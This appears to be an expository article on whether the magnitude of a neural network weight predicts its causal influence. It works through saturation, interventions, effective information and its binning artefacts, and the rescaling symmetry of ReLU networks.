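# Connection weight magnitude and causal influence in neural networks

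## Weights, activation functions and the ways to measure an effect

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many small steps of the same kind. Its basic part is the unit, or neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a number called the connection's weight. The unit then adds the products and a constant, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments that reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples.

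A neural network can have a few dozen weights or many billions, and anyone who wants to understand it or make it smaller has to decide which weights to look at. The natural candidates are those with the largest magnitude, or absolute value, so −5 counts as much as 5. This approach dates back at least to an algorithm that Garson published in 1991. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) describes the algorithm as estimating each input's importance to the output by taking the absolute values of all the weights and multiplying the weight matrices together, layer by layer. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues call the link between weight size and importance "a common assumption" of the field and dispute it.

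The question is whether a weight with a larger magnitude |w| has more causal influence, meaning that changing or removing it changes the network's behaviour more than doing the same to a smaller weight.

### One unit and three activation functions

For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a bias b, a unit computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

y = f(z)

Here z is the summed input, f is the activation function, and y is the unit's activation, or output. When an input rises, a positive weight raises z and a negative weight lowers it. A weight of zero is the same as no connection.

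Three activation functions matter for what follows.

- The sigmoid, f(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at z = 0.
- The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, f(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ), has the same shape but runs from −1 to 1 and passes through zero.
- The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, f(z) = max(0, z), is flat at zero for every negative sum and returns every positive sum unchanged.

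| Summed input z | Sigmoid | Tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | −0.9999 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.269 | −0.762 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.9999 | 5 |

A small change in one input is multiplied first by the weight wᵢ and then by f′(z), the slope of the activation function at the current sum, so its effect on the output is proportional to wᵢ × f′(z). Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) base their comparison of explanation methods on this product in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. The slope ranges from 0 to 0.25 for the sigmoid and from 0 to 1 for tanh and ReLU.

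Since the slope of the activation function lies between 0 and 1, the unit's output can change by at most |wᵢ| times the change in the input. A small weight therefore guarantees a small response relative to the change in input, at least in the unit it feeds. The response can still be small when the weight is large, because the slope is close to zero when the unit is saturated.

### A unit with no curve at all

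The assumption looks safest in a purely linear unit, where f returns the sum unchanged (y = z), but even there "influence" has several meanings.

In a linear unit, raising input i by one changes the output by exactly wᵢ, whatever the other inputs are, so the size of this effect depends only on the weight's magnitude. Deleting the connection instead removes wᵢxᵢ from the output, an effect that depends on the input as much as on the weight. For example, a connection with a weight of 0.1 and an input of 100 contributes 10 to the output, while a connection with a weight of 5, fifty times larger, and an input of 0.1 contributes only 0.5.

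One can also change the weight itself. Adding a small fixed amount d to wᵢ changes the output by d × xᵢ, regardless of the weight's original size. Raising the weight by 1% changes the output by 0.01 × wᵢxᵢ, a hundredth the size of the change from deleting the connection. For a linear unit, a 1% increase and deletion therefore rank connections in the same order.

Another measure is the share of the output's variance that comes through each connection over a set of examples. For a linear model with independent inputs, *Quantile based global sensitivity measures* (2016) gives the share of input i as wᵢ² Var(xᵢ) divided by the sum of the same term over all inputs. Suppose the first input has a mean of about 100 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second has a mean of about 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The first connection then accounts for about 1% of the variance and the second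 for about 99%, the reverse of their ranking by deletion. The two measures differ because an input that stays near 100 adds a large amount to the sum, but nearly the same amount on every example, much as a bias would.

| Measure, linear unit | Formula | w = 0.1, x = 100 | w = 5, x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the input by 1 | w | 0.1 | 5 |
| Delete the connection (size of change) | \|wx\| | 10 | 0.5 |
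| Add 0.01 to the weight | 0.01x | 1 | 0.001 |
| Raise the weight by 1% | 0.01wx | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Share of output variance | w² Var(x) / total | about 1% | about 99% |

The independence condition usually doesn't hold inside a trained network, because the units of a layer all respond to the same image or sentence. When inputs are correlated, the variance of the output gains cross terms, as the worked linear model in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) shows. Each cross term belongs to two inputs jointly, so a further rule is needed to divide it between them.

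Ancona and colleagues illustrate the role of scale with an investment example. Suppose the capital in ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar would compare the coefficients and choose the second. But if the first investment was 100,000 dollars and the second 1,000, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the final capital and the second 10,000. (The paper prints 1,000 for the last figure, but its total of 115,000 shows that this is an error.) They call the coefficient a local attribution and the coefficient multiplied by the investment a global one, and regard the two as answers to different questions.

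In a linear unit, weight magnitude determines how the inputs rank by effect only if the inputs share a scale. If the inputs are independent and have equal variance, each input's share of the output variance is wᵢ² divided by the sum of the squared weights, so the input with the largest absolute weight has the largest share. If the inputs also have the same absolute value on a given example, deleting that input changes the output most. Statisticians often standardize inputs to put them on a common scale before comparing coefficients. In a network, the inputs to a hidden unit are the outputs of other units, and their size can't be determined from the weight matrix alone.

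### Interventions

All but one of the measures above involve intervening on the unit. The exception is the variance share, which can be estimated from observation alone. This is harmless when the inputs are independent but can mislead when they are not, and the theory of causal inference associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl explains why.

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, represents a system as a set of equations, each giving the value of one variable in terms of its causes. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. The causal effect of X on Y is how Y behaves in the altered system. In the linear equation y = βx + u, raising X by one unit raises Y by β, regardless of what caused the rise in X. A weight in a linear unit is such a β, which is why the assumption that larger weights have more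 causal influence has some appeal.

Observing X is different from intervening on it. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, give the example of ice cream sales, which rise and fall with violent crime because hot weather raises both. Closing the ice cream shops removes the effect of temperature on sales but does not change the crime rate.

A unit's activation can correlate with a network's output without affecting it. Suppose two linear units A and B each copy the input x, and the output is 3B, with a weight of zero from A. A's activation correlates perfectly with the output over any set of examples, but setting A to zero changes nothing, while setting B to zero makes the output zero. A unit can also affect the output without correlating with it. If the output is A − B, it is zero for every input and correlates with neither unit, but setting either one to zero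 would change it. The first problem arises with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output.

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, measured how far the two approaches diverge. They gave five language models (networks that predict the next piece of a text) a record containing a website's name and its numerical internet address, and asked for one of the two. They then ranked the individual numbers in the output of each attention head, a part of the model that carries information from one position in the text to another. For the causal ranking, they set each number to zero and recorded how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. For the correlational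 ranking, they left the model unchanged and measured how well each number's value distinguished these retrieval prompts from simple arithmetic questions. The top-ranked number was the same in both rankings for only one of the five models. In three others, the two top-ranked numbers were different but came from the same head, and in the last they came from different heads. The researchers ran the procedure only once on each model, so the exact counts deserve less weight than the fact that the disagreement was common.

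Neural networks are unusually good subjects for interventions. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) notes that a network's computational graph is also its causal graph. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts networks with weather, brains and economies, because researchers can measure and set every variable in a network exactly. They can intervene on weights as well as activations. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2023) does this by treating weights as switches that control the flow between layers. Whether a weight's magnitude predicts its causal influence is worth asking because sorting weights by size is quick, while testing each one by experiment requires running the network many times.

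### What to change and what to read off

Three kinds of intervention recur in the cases below.

A nudge is a small change to a weight or an activation, either by a fixed amount or in proportion to its size. Its effect follows from the slope at the current point, and researchers can compute the slopes for all parts of a network together. Replacing activations instead takes a separate run for every component, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

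Ablation removes a weight or an activation, usually by setting it to zero. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also lists averages and values from other inputs as replacements. The choice of replacement can affect the result.

Randomization replaces an activation with noise generated independently of the rest of the network. In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020) randomize whole layers at once. They reason that any information the next layer shares with the noise must have come from the noise.

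Researchers can measure the effect of an intervention in several ways. The most direct is to record the change in output, either of the next unit or of the whole network. The change in loss is a stricter test, because an output can change a lot without becoming less accurate, and sometimes it becomes more accurate. For example, Mixtral 8x7B is a language model that divides part of its work among 256 sub-networks, or "experts". When Dixit and colleagues removed the expert that contributed least to arithmetic, the model's score on school mathematics problems rose slightly. Finally, researchers can rank the weights by measured effect and by magnitude, and check whether the two rankings agree.

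Dixit and colleagues compared weight magnitude with causal influence for whole neurons instead of single weights. They trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, then removed neurons in many combinations to measure each neuron's average contribution to accuracy. They correlated this contribution with the mean magnitude of the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. In networks of about 50 hidden neurons, just enough for the task, the correlation was close to zero. It was higher in larger networks, and it was high at every size when training included an L1 penalty, a term in the loss that grows with the absolute value of every weight. They suggest that the penalty drives unneeded weights toward zero, so the weights that stay large are the ones needed for the task. If so, how well magnitude predicts influence depends partly on how the network was trained.

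Interventions can also disagree about the same network. McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance in a language model with 7 billion weights and biases. The direct effect was what a layer's output added to the score of the model's preferred next word, with everything else held fixed. The total effect was the change in that score when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the change carry through the rest of the model. For most layers and prompts the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though one would expect it to be at least as large because damage to one layer should spread to later ones. Outside the late layers, the two measures correlated poorly. In their examples, when they ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed more and made up part of the loss. An ablation that changes little can therefore mean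 either that the component did little or that other components compensated for its loss.

The following cases test the assumption about magnitude. The first is a single connection that feeds a sigmoid, a tanh or a ReLU. The next cases cover ReLU networks, whose weights can be rescaled without changing what the network computes, and the practice of multiplying weights along paths. Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon delete weights by saliency, the estimated rise in loss from removing them. A small game-playing network shows the difference between cutting one connection and cutting many, and image classifiers show what happens when researchers remove small or large weights. The remaining cases come mostly from language models: pruning by weight size and input size together, single weights whose removal ruins a model, a one-layer model with large weights that hardly matter, and methods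 that score parts of a weight matrix instead of individual entries.

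## One connection through a sigmoid, a tanh and a ReLU

The simplest case is a unit with one input x, one weight w and no bias, with output f(wx). When x is 1, the summed input wx equals the weight. Deleting the connection sets this sum to zero. A nudge, here a drop in x from 1 to 0.9, shrinks it by a tenth.

### Nudging and deleting the same connection

With a weight of 10, a sigmoid unit outputs 0.99995. Deleting the connection lowers the output to 0.5. The nudge lowers the sum from 10 to 9 and the output by less than 0.0001. With a weight of 2, deletion lowers the output by 0.38 instead of 0.5, but the nudge lowers it by 0.023, nearly 300 times as much as with the weight of 10.

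| Activation function | Weight | Output at input 1 | Size of change after deletion | Size of change after lowering the input by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| Sigmoid | 2 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.023 |
| Sigmoid | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.49995 | 0.00008 |
| Tanh | 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.040 |
| Tanh | 2 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.017 |
| Tanh | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.00000003 |
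| ReLU | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| ReLU | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| ReLU | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| ReLU | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cause is saturation, meaning that a unit's output barely responds to changes in its summed input. Sigmoid and tanh saturate at both ends of the curve. At a weight of 10, the sum is far out on the flat part, where a small change in the weight barely affects the output, but deleting the connection moves the sum back to zero, across the steep part. Deletion changes the output by f(w) − f(0), the integral of the slope from 0 to w, whereas the effect of a small change depends only on the slope at w.

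For a sigmoid or a tanh in this set-up, the effect of deleting the connection keeps growing with the weight's magnitude, but more and more slowly. For the sigmoid, it is 0.493 at a weight of 5 and 0.49995 at 10. The effect of a very small nudge is proportional to w × f′(w), which rises and then falls as the weight grows. For the sigmoid, it peaks at a weight of about 1.54, where w × tanh(w/2) = 1. For tanh, it peaks at half that weight, about 0.77.

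Shrinking the weight by 10% has the same effect as shrinking the input by 10%, so the last column of the table holds for either. In a sigmoid unit, unlike a linear one, ranking connections by the effect of a small proportional change in weight can give the opposite order from ranking them by the effect of deletion, as it does for the weights of 2 and 10.

Deleting a large weight can also have little effect when the unit is saturated. Suppose other inputs add 10 to the sigmoid unit's sum. Deleting the weight of 10 then lowers the sum from 20 to 10 but changes the output by only 0.00005, because the other inputs are enough to keep the output close to 1.

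A ReLU is linear for positive sums, so the effects of the nudge and of deletion are both exactly proportional to the weight, however large it is. For negative sums the output and the slope are both zero, so a weight of −10 appears to have no influence in the table. This is partly because the unit there has only one input. If other inputs add 3 to the sum, the unit with a weight of −10 has a sum of −7 and outputs 0. The nudge raises the sum to −6, which leaves the output at 0, but deleting the connection raises both the sum and the output to 3. Only deletion shows that the large negative weight was keeping the output at 0.

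Many language models use smoother variants of ReLU. SiLU multiplies the sum z by sigmoid(z), and GELU multiplies it by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Both are close to z for large positive sums and close to zero for large negative ones, so a large positive weight acts much as it does in a ReLU unit. In between, both curves dip below zero. SiLU reaches its minimum, about −0.28, at a sum of −1.28. A SiLU unit with a weight of −1.28 and an input of 1 is at this minimum, where the slope is zero, so the nudge changes the output by 0.002 while deletion changes it by 0.28. The maximum slope is about 1.10 for SiLU and 1.13 for GELU, so the output can change by slightly more than |w| times the change in the input.

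A gated unit computes two weighted sums of the same inputs, passes one of them (the gate) through an activation function, and multiplies the results. The effect of a weight in one sum therefore also depends on the weights in the other. If the input is 1, the gate is a sigmoid with a weight of −10, and the other sum has a weight of 100, the output is 100 × 0.000045, or 0.0045. Deleting the weight of 100 changes the output by only that 0.0045. If the gate weight is +10 instead, deleting the same weight changes the output by almost 100.

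### Effective information

Nudging or deleting a connection once shows its effect at one input. One way to describe the connection over a whole range of inputs is to feed in random values and measure how much of the randomness reaches the other end. Scythia Marrow, Eric Michaud and Erik Hoel do this in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, the study mentioned earlier for randomizing whole layers. In the version published in *Entropy* in December 2020, they directly challenge the assumption that the largest weights matter most.

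Their measure, effective information (EI), is the mutual information between a layer's input and its output when the input consists of uniform random values:

EI = I(L₁; L₂) given do(L₁ = maximum entropy)

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The "do" is Pearl's symbol for an intervention. The idea predates its use on neural networks. Hoel's *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) traces it to Tononi and Sporns's work in the early 2000s on how one part of a system influences another.

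To estimate EI, Marrow and colleagues divide the range of the activation function into equal bins. They draw a value for each input unit independently and uniformly from that range (0 to 1 for a sigmoid), pass the values through the layer, and note which bins the inputs and outputs fall into. After many draws, they calculate the mutual information from the table of counts.

For a single connection, they plotted EI against the weight, using 30,000 random inputs and 8, 16, 32 or 64 bins. At a weight near zero, all outputs land in one or two bins and carry almost no information about the input. As the weight grows, the outputs spread over more bins and EI rises, but at larger weights it falls again. For a sigmoid with a weight of 10, for example, half of the inputs between 0 and 1 give a sum above 5, where every output is between 0.993 and 1.

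EI reportedly peaks at a weight of e ≈ 2.72 for sigmoid, coth(1) ≈ 1.31 for tanh and 1 for ReLU. Marrow and colleagues conclude that the most important weights in a network may be those with the most causal effect rather than those with the highest absolute value. They mark the three peak weights on their plots without deriving them, and the curves are too flat near the top for a simulation of this size to distinguish e from, say, 2.7. The sigmoid peaks at a larger weight than the 1.54 found above for a small nudge because EI covers every input from 0 to 1, and smaller inputs need a larger weight to reach the same sum.

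The position of each peak also depends on the input range. If the inputs to the sigmoid ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a weight of 0.27 would produce the same sums that a weight of e produced before, so the peak would move to 0.27.

### Why ReLU should have no peak

A peak makes sense for a function that saturates at high sums, but ReLU doesn't saturate there. A weight of 2 spreads the outputs twice as widely as a weight of 1, and anyone who saw the exact output could recover the input from either. The bins, rather than saturation, explain the peak at 1.

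In a simple example, inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the input and output ranges, both 0 to 1, are each divided into eight bins. With a weight of 1, each input bin maps onto its own output bin, so EI is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. With a weight of 0.5, the outputs fill only four bins, each shared by two input bins, and EI drops to 2 bits. With a weight of 2, half of the outputs exceed 1 and fall outside the bins.

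The result depends on what happens to these overflowing values. If they go into the top bin, that bin holds 9/16 of the outputs and the other seven hold 1/16 each, which gives an entropy of 2.22 bits. Half of the input bins spread their values evenly over two output bins, so we subtract 0.5 bits, leaving about 1.7 bits.

The code that accompanies the study, deep-ei's *Source code for deep_ei*, instead sets the ReLU range at 0 to 10 and leaves out any sample whose output falls outside it. Scaling the input and output ranges tenfold doesn't change EI, but dropping those samples does. With a weight of 2, only the lower half of the inputs remains, covering four of the eight input bins, so EI is 2 bits, the same as with a weight of 0.5.

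| Bins for the ReLU output (8 bins for inputs from 0 to 1) | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bins from 0 to 1, overflow dropped | 2 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 8 bins from 0 to 1, overflow in the top bin | 2 | 3 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 8 bins from 0 to 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 bins refitted to the outputs of each weight | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| As many bins as needed, each as wide as an input bin | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

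The peak lies at the weight that stretches the input range to exactly fill the output range, and the two ranges are equal in the code. Widening the output range to 0 to 4 moves the peak to a weight of 4, and refitting the bins for each weight removes the peak. Marrow and colleagues find the same curve shape for each number of bins they try, but the number of bins does not create the peak. Their code can also fit the output range to the data, an option that the deep-ei documentation says "should be used with great caution".

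In an earlier study, *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) found a different curve for ReLU. They were examining a theory that networks first gather information about their inputs and later discard some of it. They built a model with a single weight before the activation function, gave it normally distributed inputs and sorted its outputs into bins. With ReLU, the information the binned outputs carried about the inputs rose without limit as the weight grew. With tanh, it rose and then fell towards about one bit, because at very large weights the output shows little more than whether the input was positive or negative.

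They consider the choice of bins somewhat arbitrary because the network itself has none. Without bins or added noise, a continuous output that is fully determined by the input carries infinite information about that input.

deep-bottleneck's *Minimal model*, a simulation in the documentation of a software package, repeated this test with eleven activation functions and weights from 0.1 to 19.9. With one set of bins for all weights, the information fell only for functions that saturate at both ends. With bins refitted for each weight, it stayed constant for a linear unit and for many functions that do not saturate, and still fell for those that saturate at both ends. It also fell for two others, ELU and softplus, so even refitted bins do not separate the functions cleanly by saturation. The notebook leaves open which way of binning is valid.

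Marrow and colleagues answer the point about infinite information by noting that EI settles to a definite value once the number of bins is fixed. For a single ReLU connection with a weight of 1, however, that value grows by one bit each time the number of bins doubles, from 3 bits with 8 bins to 6 bits with 64. But they found that more bins made little difference in a layer of 30 units feeding 30 others, when they measured one pair of units at a time while randomizing all the inputs. In that case, the other 29 inputs act as noise on the connection, which keeps the information finite.

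Later work on EI replaces the bins with noise of a fixed size. Liu, Yuan and Zhang (2024), in *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems*, derive a formula for linear systems. For one connection with weight w, inputs spread over a range of length L and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, it reduces to

EI = ln( |w|L / (σ√(2πe)) )

The logarithm is natural, so the result is in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Doubling the weight always adds one bit, so there is no peak. The formula holds only when the signal is much larger than the noise. For small enough weights it gives negative values, which mutual information cannot have. A ReLU unit with positive inputs is linear, so the same formula applies.

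Zhang and Liu proposed a version for neural networks in *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) because they consider binned estimates inaccurate where probabilities are small. For one connection, the weight-dependent part of their formula is the average of ln |w × f′(wx)| over the inputs. A larger weight raises the factor w but puts more inputs where the curve is flat. With inputs from 0 to 1 for the sigmoid and −1 to 1 for tanh, this average peaks at weights of about 2.85 and 1.42, near the peaks Marrow and colleagues found. For a ReLU with positive inputs, the average again grows without limit.

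The sigmoid and tanh peaks therefore remain when the method changes, but the ReLU peak disappears. Even if it remained, a ReLU weight of 1 would not be special inside a network, because doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change what the network computes.

### Sensitivity, degeneracy and two small experiments

In a layer with several inputs, the connections to a unit interfere with one another. Marrow and colleagues separate this interference from the strength of the individual connections. They define a layer's sensitivity as the sum of each connection's EI, measured by randomizing one input at a time while holding the others at zero. Degeneracy is the information lost to overlap, computed as sensitivity minus the EI of the whole layer.

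Suppose two inputs are each 0 or 1 at random, and the output is their sum. Each input alone transmits one bit, so the sensitivity is 2 bits. Together they give an output of 0, 1 or 2, and an output of 1 doesn't show which input was on, so the EI is 1.5 bits and the degeneracy is 0.5 bits. If one of the two weights is 2 instead of 1, the output can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each value comes from only one combination of inputs. The sensitivity is still 2 bits, but the degeneracy is zero because the weights differ.

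Marrow and colleagues tracked these quantities while training small sigmoid networks without biases on two standard tasks. The Iris network classified flowers into three species from four measurements and had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 units. The other recognized handwritten digits from MNIST. To keep the computation manageable, they shrank the images from 28 × 28 to 5 × 5 pixels and kept only the digits 0 to 4. They list this network's layers as 25, 6, 6 and 5 units in the text, but they also mention four layers of connections, and their plots show 25, 6, 6, 6 and 5. They trained each network three times and used ten million random inputs for each measurement of EI.

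EI changed most while the loss was falling fastest and stayed roughly flat once the networks had begun to overfit, improving on the training examples but not on new ones. In the digit network, the layers came to differ in sensitivity and degeneracy, and many gained sensitivity first and degeneracy later. The layers of the Iris network differed less, which the researchers attribute to the simpler task. They also trained digit networks with one and five hidden layers, and both reached about the same accuracy as the original. The single hidden layer changed a great deal during training, while the five layers hardly changed. In versions with tanh and ReLU, EI followed broadly similar curves during training.

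These results are weak evidence about weight magnitude. EI depends only on the weights and the activation function, so we would expect it to change fastest when training changes the weights fastest. The link between differentiated layers and harder tasks is based on only two tasks and three runs of each network. The peaks describe connections in isolation, and the experiments didn't test whether the weights at those peaks matter most in a working network. That would require comparing the damage from deleting weights near e in a trained network with the damage from deleting weights far above e.

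### What effective information leaves out

In use, a unit rarely receives uniform random inputs. If a sigmoid unit has a weight of 10 but its input stays between 0 and 0.1 on real data, the sum stays between 0 and 1, on the steep part of the curve. Raising the input from 0.05 to 0.06 then moves the output by 0.023, while the same change through a weight of e moves it by only 0.007. The larger weight transmits more on this data, although its EI is far lower. EI's independence from the data is a drawback for someone deciding which weights matter to a network's present behaviour, but Marrow and colleagues consider it an advantage because they want to understand how networks respond to unseen inputs.

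The choice of input distribution has also been central to a dispute about causal emergence, the theory for which Hoel and others developed EI further. The theory holds that describing a system in larger units can reveal stronger causal relationships than describing it in full detail. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) recounts an objection by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that the effect disappears from the overall EI when the system's states are weighted by how often they occur. The paper accepts this for the overall EI but finds that the effect persists for individual transitions between states.

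Other objections concern how researchers group states. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) acknowledges that causation measured by EI depends on the grouping. In *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) train networks to find groupings with high EI. They also require the result to predict the original data accurately, because maximizing EI alone can produce trivial or ambiguous answers. They credit the ambiguity objection to Eberhardt and Lee. Sorting activations into bins is also a grouping, and the ReLU peak shows how much EI can depend on it.

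Neither the trained networks nor the single-connection curves include biases, which move the peaks. Without a bias, a sigmoid unit with a positive weight and inputs from 0 to 1 can only produce outputs of 0.5 or higher, and a large weight pushes most of them close to 1. With a bias of minus half the weight, the same inputs cover both sides of the curve evenly, and the unit transmits exactly as much information as a tanh unit with a quarter of the weight and inputs from −1 to 1. If the tanh peak is at 1.31, the sigmoid peak with this bias is at 5.25, almost twice e.

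EI also doesn't depend on the task. It measures how much information gets through a connection, whether or not the rest of the network uses it. A tanh connection with a very large weight transmits only about one bit, the sign of its input. If the network's output depends only on whether that input is positive, deleting the connection could ruin the result. Another connection might transmit five bits that have no effect on the output. Measuring that difference requires intervening on the connection and following the effect through to the output or the loss.

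Computing EI for larger networks is also difficult, because the number of combinations of bins grows exponentially with the number of units. With 8 bins, a layer of six units feeding six others has about 69 billion combinations of inputs and outputs. Marrow and colleagues show that ten million random samples are enough for EI to level off in layers up to this width. The first layer of their digit network, however, has 25 inputs, which with 8 bins have about 4 × 10²² combinations, so nearly every sample would have a different combination. This makes the EI for that layer less reliable than for the others, and the problem is worse in language models, whose layers are often thousands of units wide. Adding up the information between single pairs of units takes much less computation, but it misses effects that arise only when several inputs act together.

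## Rescaling a ReLU network and multiplying weights along paths

A ReLU network computes the same function after every weight into one of its ReLU units is multiplied by a positive number and every weight out of that unit is divided by the same number. Two ReLU networks can therefore give identical outputs on every input but differ in which weights are largest in magnitude.

### Why the function stays the same

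Suppose a hidden unit has incoming weights w₁ to wₙ, a bias b and an outgoing weight vₖ to each unit k in the next layer. If its summed input is z, it contributes vₖ × max(0, z) to the sum of unit k. Multiplying the incoming weights and the bias by a > 0 changes the summed input to az. Since a is positive, az has the same sign as z, and max(0, az) = a × max(0, z). With the outgoing weight divided by a, the contribution to unit k is

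(vₖ/a) × max(0, az) = (vₖ/a) × a × max(0, z) = vₖ × max(0, z)

Unit k receives the same input as before, so nothing after it changes either. One can rescale each hidden unit this way by its own factor, so a network with 1,000 hidden ReLU units has 1,000 freely adjustable scales.

For example, a unit with an input of 1, no bias, an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to the next unit's input. With a = 0.1, the weights become 0.4 and 5. The contribution is still 2, but the outgoing weight is now larger than the incoming one.

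| Intervention | Change in output, weights 4 and 0.5 | Change in output, weights 0.4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete either weight | −2 | −2 |
| Raise either weight by 10% | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Add 0.1 to the incoming weight | +0.05 | +0.5 |
| Add 0.1 to the outgoing weight | +0.4 | +0.04 |

Deleting a weight multiplies it by 0, and raising it by 10% multiplies it by 1.1. Either change gives the same result whether it is made before or after rescaling, because the order of two multiplications doesn't matter. The effect of adding a fixed amount does depend on the weight's scale, even though that scale has no bearing on the network's outputs. For example, adding 0.1 raises a weight of 4 by 2.5% but a weight of 0.4 by 25%.

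Rescaling preserves some magnitude comparisons. In a network with one hidden layer, it multiplies all the weights into a given hidden unit by the same factor, so their order stays the same. In a deeper network, the order can change for weights into a unit in the second hidden layer, because those weights come from units that each have their own factor.

### Tanh, gated units and normalization

The proof works only if the activation function satisfies f(az) = a × f(z) for positive a, which is called positive homogeneity. *Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2017) notes that ReLU has this property and sigmoids do not. Tanh also lacks it. With an input of 1, a tanh unit with an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 0.5 contributes 0.50 to the next sum, while one with weights of 0.4 and 5 contributes 1.90, even though both pairs multiply to 2.

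For a tanh unit, −1 is the only factor other than 1 that works for every input. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of the unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights changes neither the function nor the weights' magnitudes. A sigmoid unit also allows a sign flip if the next layer's biases are adjusted to cancel a constant. The size of a weight in a tanh or sigmoid network therefore affects the function, because it determines how much of the curve the unit uses.

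SiLU and GELU are not positively homogeneous, but one can still rescale a gated unit through the weighted sum that skips the activation function. Multiplying that sum's weights and bias by *a* and dividing the unit's outgoing weights by *a* leaves the network's output unchanged, whatever activation function the gate uses. Language models with gated units therefore have some weights whose scale is arbitrary, even if they contain no ReLUs.

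Normalization can remove the effect of the scale of a unit's incoming weights. Batch normalization takes the unit's summed inputs over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Sums of 1 and 3 become −1 and 1, and so do sums of 10 and 30. Multiplying all the incoming weights by ten therefore has no effect downstream, even if the outgoing weights stay the same. In practice this is only approximately true, because the method adds a small constant to the denominator. A trained network also normally uses a stored mean and standard deviation, which would have to be rescaled along with the weights.

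The relative sizes of a unit's incoming weights still matter. A normalized unit with incoming weights of 3 and 1 behaves like one with 30 and 10, but not like one with 3 and 10. Layer normalization computes the mean and standard deviation across the values in a layer instead of across examples, so rescaling has no effect only when it multiplies all the weights that produce those values by the same factor.

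### How training sets the scale

Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, used the rescaling symmetry to criticize gradient descent, the standard training method. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. In the example above, the slope of the output with respect to the incoming weight equals the outgoing weight, which is 0.5 before rescaling and 5 after. One training step therefore changes the incoming weight ten times as much after rescaling, and a hundred times as much relative to its size. As a result, two networks that compute the same function before a step can compute different functions after it.

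To see how much this matters, they trained networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units on four sets of small images. Some runs began with incoming weights of similar overall size at every unit. For the others, they took the same starting networks, picked a hidden unit at random 2,000 times, and rescaled it each time by ten times a random factor. Gradient descent did much worse from the rescaled start, and many of its error curves were too high to fit on the plots. Their method, which adjusts each step for the weights along the paths through a connection, gave the same curves from both starts.

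In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used the symmetry to challenge a popular explanation of why trained networks work on new examples, which is that training ends in a flat minimum, where the loss rises slowly as the weights change. They showed that rescaling can make the curvature of the loss around a minimum arbitrarily large without changing any predictions. When rescaling multiplies a layer's weights by a factor a, it divides the slopes of the loss with respect to those weights by a, and the curvatures by a². The product of a weight and its slope therefore stays the same, as does the product of the squared weight and its curvature.

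Although the scale is arbitrary, magnitude can still be a useful guide to importance, partly because training does not set the scale at random. Networks usually start from random weights of a standard size, and many training methods include weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In the example, that sum is 16.25 for weights of 4 and 0.5, and 25.16 for weights of 0.4 and 5. If the product stays at 2, the sum reaches its minimum of 4 when both weights are √2, or about 1.41. Weight decay thus favours equal sizes for these two weights, which matches the equal effects of deleting them.

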